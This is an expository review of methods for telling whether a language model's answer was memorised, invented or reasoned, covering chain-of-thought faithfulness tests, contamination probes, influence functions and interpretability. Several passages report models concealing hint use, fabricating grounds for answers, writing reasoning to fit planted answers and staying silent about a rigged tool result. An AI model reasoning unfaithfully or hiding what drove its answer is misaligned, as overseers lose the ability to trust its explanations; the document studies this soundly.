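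How early the answer settles depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with the judgement of a second model, which read the same partial reasoning and reported whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On MMLU questions, forced answers matched the final answer well from the start, long before the second model could tell what the final answer would be. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, R1's forced answers began near chance and improved at about the same rate as the second model's predictions. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast. Boppana and colleagues suggest that MMLU mainly requires recall, while GPQA requires several steps.

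An early answer is consistent with recall but doesn't prove it, because the model may have worked the answer out without writing down the steps. The test shows only that the model could answer without writing them down.

The results of removing single sentences are even harder to interpret. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this on 16 frontier models with sentiment and mathematics questions. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary, and the paper calls the reasoning "decorative", which seems too strong. If a tester deletes "408 − 39 = 369" but leaves "17 × 24 = 408", most models can redo the subtraction and still reach the answer, even though the deleted step may have mattered the first time.

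Cutting reasoning off by accident can also distort results. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) examined a model that recommends walking to a car wash, even though the car has to get there. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking appeared to help, and 45–95% of responses were wrong, depending on the conditions. But 31 responses had run out of tokens before reaching an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 85–100% were wrong and thinking no longer appeared to help.

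### Inserting an error or planting a memory

A tester can also change a step, for example by replacing 408 with 418. If the model then answers 379, it used the number in the text. If it still answers 369, it may have answered without using the text, or it may have corrected the mistake.

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of interference with a planted memory. They trained open models of up to 32 billion parameters to give particular wrong answers to multiple-choice questions the models had previously answered correctly. Separately, they added a misleading line to the reasoning, such as a claim that a reliable expert favours option B. Each change altered some answers in every setting. When the planted memory and the misleading line pointed to different wrong options, some answers matched the memory and others matched the line.

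Some models also wrote reasoning that led to the planted answer. These are unusually clear cases of steps written to fit a memory, because the researchers knew where the wrong answer came from. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's output did this more often than models trained by reinforcement learning, and larger models did it less often. Models also adopted planted answers less often in mathematics and logic than in other subjects.

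Cutting or editing the model's reasoning requires the tester to write part of the model's output, which some commercial services no longer allow. Tests that use hints or reversed comparisons need only ordinary prompts.

### Adding a hint

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave models sets of similar prompts that differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention it.

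Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA with explicit hints added. The six types of hint included a user's suggested answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a hint changed the model's answer, faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

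Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the share of these whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend partly on the classification method, since three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking but only 28.6% of the final replies, so a tester who can't see the thinking would miss most of them.

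Multiple-choice questions also let a model reach the hinted option by guessing. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead used mathematics questions with whole-number answers. It kept only questions that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be decoded, such as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002.

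Models often didn't mention the simple clues. But among 21,272 responses with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. However, the models usually ignored clues, so METR had to write an unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues, and this prompt may also have encouraged the models to mention them.

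Newer models show a similar pattern. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models on GPQA questions that they could already answer at least half the time. When hints were simple, every model followed them without disclosing it at a rate above the no-hint baseline. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points to 38, the latter for GPT-5.5. When hints required calculation, the excess was at most 5 points. Dhoot notes that models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them or were less inclined to follow them.

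Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that leaves out a hint may only be incomplete, not false. Allowing models more computation for the answer made them mention hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

The model can use a memorised answer, like a simple hint, without writing anything down. A long calculation is more like the Latin clue, which the model needs written steps to use. Written steps are therefore better evidence of reasoning when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without them.

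### Asking a comparison both ways round

Some explanations fail without any hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" They wrote 4,834 pairs about properties like location and release date, and drew ten responses to each question at temperature 0.7.

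In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. For the first question, it compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. For the second, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200, and one of these responses gave the reason that "south of" meant little for places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible alone, but the model can't have been applying the same rule to both questions.

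The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one where that leaning gives the wrong answer.

By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. Rates near zero are hard to interpret, because the researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering.

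The wording could also have changed which facts the models recalled. This can't explain cases where a model kept the same facts but changed its argument, which made up 18% of unfaithful pairs in the median model. In another 52%, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model chose facts to suit its answer, because it gave the correct value in one version and a wrong one in the other. But they selected pairs with a large difference in accuracy, and such pairs will tend to show that pattern whatever its cause, so unreliable recall remains a possible explanation for them.

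More reasoning didn't always help. With 1,024 tokens for thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one "unknown" response on 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that fell to 6.5%, but the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. The researchers read the responses and found that, with the larger limit, the model sometimes made up grounds for a yes or no on questions it had declined to answer with the smaller one.

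A model can also give a correct answer with written steps that don't support it. One competition problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, tried a single example for *n* = 2, then referred to a "careful examination" and concluded correctly that only *n* = 1 works. The answer must have come from somewhere other than the stated proof. The model may have remembered the problem, but memory can't explain all such shortcuts, because similar ones appeared on an exam held after the models' training data ended.

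### The Zero-CoT Probe

Written reasoning may hide that a model has memorised an answer, so a tester can make the model answer without writing out any reasoning. The Zero-CoT (chain of thought) Probe from Lan and colleagues does this with original questions and with variants of equal difficulty. A model should do about equally well on both if it calculates the answers silently, but better on the originals if it has memorised them.

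With written reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math solved 94.6% of paraphrased GSM8K problems from its training data and 96.2% of the variants, so comparing the two did not reveal any memorisation. Without written reasoning, it solved 42.3% of the paraphrased problems and 33.2% of the variants.

The variants form the *reference set*. In one original problem, six books make a 12-inch stack with 80 pages to the inch, and the solver must find the average number of pages per book, which is 160. In its variant, five notebooks make a 15-inch stack with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. One language model wrote the variants, and two others had to agree that each solution was right. Five students checked 200 of the variants, found 198 correct and judged 187 to be as hard as the original.

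With open models, the tester writes the beginning of the reply, up to the point where the final answer belongs. With closed models, the tester adds an instruction to give only the final answer. Lan and colleagues then compare the two sets of questions on four metrics:

- **Accuracy** is the share of immediate answers that are correct.
- **Consistency** is the share that match the model's own answer with full reasoning, so it doesn't need an answer key.
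- **First-token probability** is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the correct answer.
- **All-token probability** is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all its tokens.

If the correct answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the first-token probability is 0.9 and the all-token probability is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The two probability metrics can detect a memory that is too weak to produce the right answer, but they require more access to the model.

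### Contamination Confidence

A statistical test then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large in favour of the originals if the model had no real advantage on them. For accuracy and consistency, the researchers use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the model succeeds on one version and fails on the other. Without memorisation, the successes in these pairs should split about evenly between the two versions. For the probability metrics, the researchers resample the questions 10,000 times.

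They convert the p-value into a *Bayes factor*, which measures how much more likely the data are if the model is contaminated than if it isn't. The exact value is unknown, but a standard formula gives an upper bound:

$$BF = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{-e\,p\,\ln p} & \text{if } p \le 1/e \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } p > 1/e. \end{cases}$$

If contamination was as likely as not before the test, the Contamination Confidence is

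$$C = \frac{BF}{BF+1}.$$

The score runs from 0.5 to 1. A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of 0.71, 0.01 gives 0.89 and 0.001 gives 0.98. Because the Bayes factor is an upper bound, a score of 0.89 means the probability of contamination is at most 89%, if the odds were even before the test. A score of 0.5 means the test found no evidence of contamination, not that there is a 50% chance of it.

Lan and colleagues say that the score also measures how severe the contamination is, but the gap in accuracy is a better guide to severity because the score depends heavily on the number of questions. In one of their experiments, the score rose from 0.578 with 50 questions to 0.794 with 100 and 1.000 with 1,000, while the gap stayed at about ten percentage points.

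### What the probe found

The researchers first tested two mathematics models on questions that their developers reported using for training, and on GSM1K, a set of school problems published too late for either model to have seen. The table gives the accuracy of immediate answers and the score for the original wording.

| Model and questions | Variants | Originals | Paraphrased originals | Contamination Confidence |
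|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K (seen) | 21.7% | 29.7% | 27.3% | 0.993 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH (seen) | 20.4% | 37.3% | 30.0% | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH (seen) | 31.3% | 49.3% | 43.1% | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K (new) | 18.3% | 16.0% | – | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (new) | 22.2% | 23.3% | – | 0.500 |

Paraphrasing the seen questions removed between 30% and 43% of the gap, so the models had linked the answers partly to the wording, but much of the link remained after paraphrasing. The GSM1K results show that the method of writing variants doesn't by itself make the questions harder.

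Lan and colleagues then deliberately contaminated two models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math on half of a set of olympiad problems, and Qwen3-8B on half of a mixture of physics, chemistry, business and finance questions. The models saw six paraphrases of each training question but never the original wording. When the researchers tested them on the original questions, the scores were close to 1 for the half used in training and between 0.50 and 0.64 for the other half.

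The results for released models, tested on public test questions, are less clear. The table gives the Contamination Confidence from two of the metrics.

| Model | GSM8K, accuracy | GSM8K, all-token | MATH-500, accuracy | MATH-500, all-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.617 | 0.998 | 0.520 | above 0.998 |
| Qwen3 | 0.501 | 0.565 | 0.715 | above 0.998 |
| GPT-4o | 0.855 | – | 0.984 | – |
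| GPT-5.1 | 0.550 | – | 0.549 | – |

The accuracy score for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 is close to the minimum, even though this model family completed more than half of those problems word for word in the truncation test described earlier. The probability metric detected the contamination that the accuracy score missed. The low scores for GPT-5.1 come only from its outputs, so they are weak evidence that it hadn't seen the questions. Lan and colleagues say they make no claim about its training data.

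### Objections to the probe

One objection is that a model may calculate without writing. Lan and colleagues reply that they use the reference set for this reason, since silent calculation should work equally well on the variants. Their reply holds as long as the model fails on enough variants. GPT-5.1 already answered 54% of the GSM8K variants immediately. If a model answered 99% of them, its score on the originals could be at most one percentage point higher, even if it had memorised every original.

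Models also differ in how much they can work out without writing. Dhoot asked models for the remainder when the product of two large numbers is divided by 4. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could give it without written reasoning, while most of the other models needed to write out their working. The task is easier than full multiplication because it requires only the last two digits of each number. Still, testers will need harder problems for stronger models.

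A model may also reason despite being told to answer at once. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that some open models, when their thinking was cut off very early, continued to reason in the part of the reply meant for the answer. Lan and colleagues therefore checked the closed models. GPT-4o gave only an answer on at least 92.8% of the MATH-500 questions and variants, and GPT-5.1 on at least 98.6%. Both did so on all GSM8K questions, and neither service reported any hidden reasoning tokens. The researchers accept that such instructions may work less well on future models. Users can't switch thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2, so an instruction can shorten the visible reply but can't guarantee that the model skipped the reasoning.

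The current method also needs numerical problems. Lan and colleagues reply that the probe requires only immediate answers and a valid reference set, so it could be extended to other problems if there were a way to write variants of them. Writing variants of factual questions is difficult because each one asks for a different fact, which may be more or less famous than the original.

A developer could try to defeat the probe by training on variants as well as the original questions. The researchers tested this by training Qwen3-8B on three paraphrased and three renumbered versions of each question. The model still answered 39.2% of the originals but only 28.6% of the secret reference set, for a score of 0.987. They argue that if training on variants did close this gap, the model would have learned to solve the problems, and clearing it would be correct.

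### When the answer depends on the written steps

If changing a step reliably changes the answer, the model used the text, but it may have memorised the steps. For example, it might have memorised a worked solution to the pencil problem without a direct link from the question to 369. It would then have to recite the solution to reach the answer, so cutting the text would make it fail even if it had never calculated anything. Dependence on the text is also weaker evidence of reasoning on factual questions because, as described earlier, writing can help a model recall a fact.

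An answer that doesn't depend on the written steps doesn't prove that the steps are false. A model may calculate 369 silently and then write out the same calculation, which would be post hoc but accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* challenges the use of dependence as a measure of faithfulness, since a model that can answer correctly without the steps depends on them less. There is no general standard for settling such disputes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that even the tests designed to provide known cases of faithful reasoning are tied to particular tasks.

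Suppose a model answers the original problem correctly with 369 when it must answer immediately, but usually fails the 18-box variant under the same condition. It gets both right when it can write out its reasoning. It has probably memorised 369, but it can also calculate. When it writes out its reasoning for the original problem, 369 could come from memory or from the calculation. If the tester changes 408 to 418 in that reasoning and the model answers 379, it has used the written calculation instead of the memorised number, at least in that response.

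## Can the tests be checked against the model's internals and training data?

When a model answers 369 to the 18-box variant, a tester infers that it recalled the answer to the original problem, but nobody observed where the number came from. To find out how often such inferences are wrong, researchers need answers whose origin they already know or can measure in another way.

A second black-box test is a poor reference for checking the first. For example, the labels in the knights-and-knaves study came from variants of the puzzles, so a classifier that predicted the labels perfectly would also reproduce every mistake in them. Better evidence can come from questions planted in the training data, the training documents behind an answer, or the model's activations.

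### Planting questions in the training data

Suppose a researcher writes 200 new school problems, picks 100 at random and adds them, with answers, to a model's training text. Because the split is random, the two halves should be about equally hard. If a contamination test gives the planted half consistently higher scores, the difference comes from the training. Training a second model on the other half strengthens the comparison, because each problem is then in only one model's training text. The researcher can also vary the number of copies to measure how often a problem must appear before the test detects it.

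This design establishes what was in the training text, but a model trained on the pencil problem may still calculate 369 rather than recall it. To distinguish the two, the researcher can plant a wrong answer, such as 512, in the training text. If the model then answers 512, it has almost certainly recalled the number, because neither the correct calculation nor a likely mistake leads to it. Wang and colleagues planted wrong answers in this way when they studied written reasoning.

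Made-up and reasoned answers are easier to produce deliberately. If the researcher invents a person and asks for her birthday, any date the model gives is made up. For a reasoned answer, the researcher can ask for the product of two random ten-digit numbers, as described earlier. With answers of all three kinds, the researcher can count how often a test identifies the right origin.

Planted cases may not resemble ordinary ones. A real exam question may appear once in the training text, or several times in different wordings, long before training ends. Researchers often add identical copies at the end of training, and use small models because they are cheap to train. These choices can determine whether a test works, as they did in the small-model contamination study. Oren and colleagues came closer to ordinary training by planting test sets while training a model from scratch, but their model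 was also small.

A planted falsehood is also unusual because, to answer 512, the model must have stored the number firmly enough to override its own arithmetic. A correct memory doesn't have to override the arithmetic, so a test that works on planted falsehoods may miss correct answers that the model has stored weakly.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

If a model's developer publishes the training text, a tester can search it for the question. A search for "17 boxes of 24 pencils" finds exact copies but misses translations and most rewordings. It also can't show whether a copy affected the answer.

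Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated that effect. The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results, but this is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. The researchers instead used influence functions, which estimate the result from the model that already exists:

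$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L(x,\theta)$ is the model's prediction error on document $x$, and $f$ is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer. The matrix $H$ describes how the training error curves as the parameters change. A document gets a high score if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more probable. A score of 1 means the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable.

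Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million training documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, and 40 mathematical questions that required doing simple arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving an equation.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Some of these documents were in Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for the English wording would have missed them. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even when they counted steps spread over several documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did include documents containing the result of a step, but these documents did not rank in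 the top 500.

The influential documents for mathematics tended to explain a method instead. The top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the questions used different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such pattern.

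For the pencil problem, one could compare the documents that most influence the answers for 17 and 18 boxes. If the same pages about multiplication raise the probability of both correct answers, the model is probably applying a method. If one page strongly affects the answer for 17 boxes but has no effect on the answer for 18, the model may have stored the answer for 17.

The estimates have some experimental support. When Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a set used for further training and retrained the model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. But the 5 million documents are only a sample of the training text, so they could have missed a rare page with a complete solution. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the top documents were clearly relevant and the same pattern appeared across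 many questions. They also ignored the later training on example answers. Some of the similarity they found between questions came from the format of the written steps.

The method is impractical for routine use because ranking a model's entire training text for a single question would take about as much computation as the original training.

### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

A model computes its output in a series of layers, each of which adds to a list of numbers for every token. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes reasoning from recall. They took one set of questions that call for reasoning, $R$, and another that call for memory, $M$. If $h(x)$ is the list of numbers at the last token of question $x$ in a given layer,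 the direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x \in M} h(x).$$

In four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this direction separated mathematics problems from factual questions in more than one language. It also tracked how much reasoning a question seemed to need. GPT-4o scored questions from a difficult multiple-choice exam on a scale from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning). The rank correlation between these scores and the questions' positions along the direction was 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B.

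The researchers then steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction, $\alpha r$, to its activations while it was answering. Steering towards reasoning raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%, and steering towards memory raised its accuracy on PopQA's factual questions from 33.4% to 35.6%. Some other scores didn't change, even though the researchers had tuned $\alpha$ on separate questions.

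Hong and colleagues' most useful result for checking black-box tests is that accuracy fell more on the GSM-Symbolic variants than on GSM8K when they pushed the models away from reasoning. A slight push improved the GSM8K scores a little. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly relying on memory. That would fit the idea behind variant tests, but the variants also tend to have larger numbers, and any disturbance might affect harder arithmetic more.

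In another experiment, they chose 184 questions that the model had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's score. Steering raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy on questions chosen for their wrong answers can only go up.

The main limitation is that the labels describe the questions rather than how the model produced its answers. A model may have memorised the answer to a well-known arithmetic problem, yet its activations could still lie on the reasoning side because the question looks like arithmetic.

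### How a model adds numbers and recognises names

Circuit studies try to trace how a model produces a particular answer. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in Anthropic's online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers broke the model's activations into *features*, patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas. They then drew *attribution graphs*, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the next token, and suppressed or strengthened features to see whether the output changed as expected from the graphs.

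To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other combined the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had calculated the answer, but not by the method it described.

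*A geometric calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains addition using different components. It describes numbers as positions on several circles. On a circle with 100 positions, 17 and 18 are very close together, but a separate feature for odd and even numbers helps tell them apart. In both accounts, the model calculates the sum.

The same addition features also appeared where a tester might expect recall. In one passage, Claude predicted 1995 as the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* by combining the volume number with information about when the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model calculated the year from a remembered date, so sorting questions into factual and mathematical ones, as both Ruis and Hong did, would wrongly group this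 answer with the factual ones.

The study also found a mechanism that helps to explain invented answers. Claude's features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it recognised the name and answered basketball. When it was asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. It named a sport for Batkin when the researchers activated the features for known answers.

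A model sometimes recognises a name without knowing the fact it was asked for. When Claude was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Its features for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. If a model names the same wrong paper every time, repeated sampling won't expose the error, but the model's activations might show that it recognised only the author.

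These explanations are incomplete. Interventions in the Transformer Circuits Thread study often had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and some did not work as expected. For example, activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Michael Jordan.

### Estimating semantic entropy from one run

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, used activations to predict how much a model's answers would vary. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To train one, the researchers saved the activations $h$ from a single answer to each question, then drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and calculated their semantic entropy. They marked each entropy as high or low and fitted the formula

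$$P(\text{high entropy}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The probe can then estimate the entropy for a new question from one run of the model. Training it requires repeated sampling, but not an answer key.

Across several models and sets of questions, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95. They did almost as well using activations from the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer. One set of biomedical questions included many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because few different answers are possible, and this explains some of the high scores.

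A further experiment suggests that the probes detect more than the type of question. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions, each with a passage containing the information needed to answer it. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although the probe had not been trained on questions with passages.

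Sampling five to ten answers takes about five to ten times as much computation as generating one, while a trained probe adds almost none but is somewhat less accurate. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes detected wrong answers to unfamiliar kinds of questions better than probes trained on correctness did, but not as well as semantic entropy calculated from ten samples.

A semantic entropy probe is trained on semantic entropy measurements, so it can't serve as an independent check on them. Even a perfectly accurate probe would miss the same wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

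### Translating activations into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations, but the training does not directly require the descriptions to be true.

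In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and they influenced its final answer more than the tool's result did. This is good evidence that the answer didn't come from the tool, but less clear evidence that the model calculated it, because a model that remembered the result would also have had the answer before using the tool.

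The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check claims about the text against the text itself, but they had no general way to check claims about the model's internal processing. If a description of the pencil problem mentions a familiar exercise, that is a reason to try a variant, not proof of recall.

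Such tools are becoming more important because stronger models can do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitoring its models, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

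Another approach is to look for the intermediate results of a calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than two earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary. If the lens showed 408 before a model answered 369 without written reasoning, that would suggest the model calculated the answer, although it might also have recalled 408 as part of a stored solution.

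### Where the evidence agrees and where it may conflict

The different kinds of evidence agree best on simple arithmetic. The circuit study found routes for calculating sums, the training documents that influenced mathematical answers mostly taught methods, and many models keep most of their accuracy when a tester changes the numbers in a problem. However, these results come from different models and questions. They support the general claim that models can calculate, but can't confirm a variant test's result for a particular answer.

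The *Polymer* citation shows how the tests could conflict with the internal evidence. If a model gives 1995 in every sample and under every rewording, a tester would probably call the answer memorised, but the attribution graph shows a calculation. Changing the volume number in the prompt wouldn't settle the matter, because the model might have stored the year of every volume. The internal evidence is better here, since changing the addition feature changed the year in the expected way.

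In other cases the behavioural evidence may be better. Suppose a model's activations lie on the reasoning side of Hong and colleagues' direction, but it answers 369 whether the shop has 17, 18 or 25 boxes. The activations may indicate only that the question looks like arithmetic, while the repeated 369 is strong evidence of recall. The two kinds of evidence can also conflict because both are partly right. A model might both calculate and recall 369 in the same run, with each process contributing to the answer's probability, so no single label describes the answer's origin.

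Researchers can test the internal methods on planted cases too. If they plant 512 as the answer to the pencil problem and the model repeats it, a reliable attribution graph should show recall and no calculation that leads to 512. This would measure the method's errors on planted falsehoods, which may differ from ordinary memories.

Even retraining the model without the pencil problem in its training text wouldn't always show where its answer came from. If the retrained model no longer answers 369, the original probably depended on having seen the problem. If the retrained model still answers 369, the original could have calculated the number but may have recalled it anyway. Hong and colleagues leave open whether the memorisation detected by removing a problem and retraining has the same mechanism as the memorisation detected by changing the question.

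## How do you turn many answers into a verdict?

After repeating, rewording and altering the pencil problem, a tester may have a few hundred replies, some of which suggest memory and some reasoning. To reach a verdict, the tester has to estimate how likely these replies would be if the model had memorised the answer, made it up or worked it out. The verdict is a probability for each of the three explanations, and it depends on how carefully the tester planned the requests.

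### Planning and running the test

1. Write down what each possible origin predicts. For 18 boxes, memory predicts 369 and reasoning predicts 393.
2. Write all the prompts, variants and correct answers. Fix the number of samples, the rules for excluding replies and the analysis.
3. Send each request in a new session, in random order, with search and other tools switched off.
4. Log the exact model version, the date, the settings and the full reply.
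5. Grade the replies without knowing which result would support which origin.
6. Run the planned analysis, and report any other analysis as exploratory.

The plan comes first because extra requests are so easy to make. If a model solves each variant 90% of the time, a tester who writes ten variants will see at least one failure 65% of the time, and could report only that failure as a sign of memory. Vaccaro (2026) shows how far such choices can change a result in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. She simulated 2,430 versions of a study of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier, varying the model, the prompt and the rules for outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Her template for registering a plan in advance therefore also has researchers report how many prompts they tried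 before settling on the final one.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its prompts and settings in March 2026, then ran them on six models released later, so the prompts couldn't have been adjusted to suit those models.

Web search has to be off because a model can find the test question online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web while answering medical questions. In a sample of 100 questions from one exam collection, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60. An answer copied from such a page could be stable and survive rewording but fail on a variant, like a memorised one.

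The log needs the model's exact version as well as its general name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) distinguishes names such as "gpt-4o", which a provider can point to a newer model, from dated versions such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". Even a dated version may change, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), and outsiders rarely check. Sending the originals and variants in random order keeps an update from looking like a difference between them, as it could if all the originals were sent on Monday and all the variants on Tuesday.

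The grader should record the answer itself as well as whether it is correct. It also helps to test the procedure where there is no real difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two sets of samples from the same model. If the analysis often finds a difference there, its other findings aren't reliable either.

### Combining results for one answer

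Suppose a tester starts with equal odds for memory, invention and reasoning. The model gives the same answer in every sample but fails on a variant. Bayes' rule combines these two results, $d_1$ and $d_2$, into a probability for each origin $o$:

$$P(o \mid d_1, d_2) = \frac{P(o)\,P(d_1 \mid o)\,P(d_2 \mid o)}{\sum_{o'} P(o')\,P(d_1 \mid o')\,P(d_2 \mid o')}.$$

The chances of each result in this table are invented for illustration.

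| Origin | Starting probability | Chance of a stable answer | Probability after a stable answer | Chance of solving the variant | Probability after also failing the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 33% | 0.95 | 44% | 0.2 | 68% |
| Made up | 33% | 0.3 | 14% | 0.1 | 24% |
| Reasoned | 33% | 0.9 | 42% | 0.9 | 8% |

Multiplying 0.95 by the 0.8 chance of failing the variant gives 0.76 for memory. The same calculation gives 0.27 for invention and 0.09 for reasoning. The three add up to 1.12, so memory's share is 0.76 / 1.12, or 68%.

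The stable answer makes it less likely that the model made the answer up, but memory and reasoning remain almost equally likely, and repeating the question more times wouldn't separate them. The variant does separate them, because a model that memorised the answer is eight times as likely to fail it as one that reasoned. If the model had solved the variant, the probability of reasoning would have risen to 79% and the probability of memory would have fallen to 18%.

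Recording which wrong answer the model gives can make the verdict much clearer. Suppose it answers the variant with the old number, 369. If the chance of that answer is 0.7 when the model is remembering, 0.1 when it is inventing and 0.0025 when it is reasoning, the probability of memory rises to 95%. These chances are invented too, but the calculation shows how much information can be lost by recording only pass or fail.

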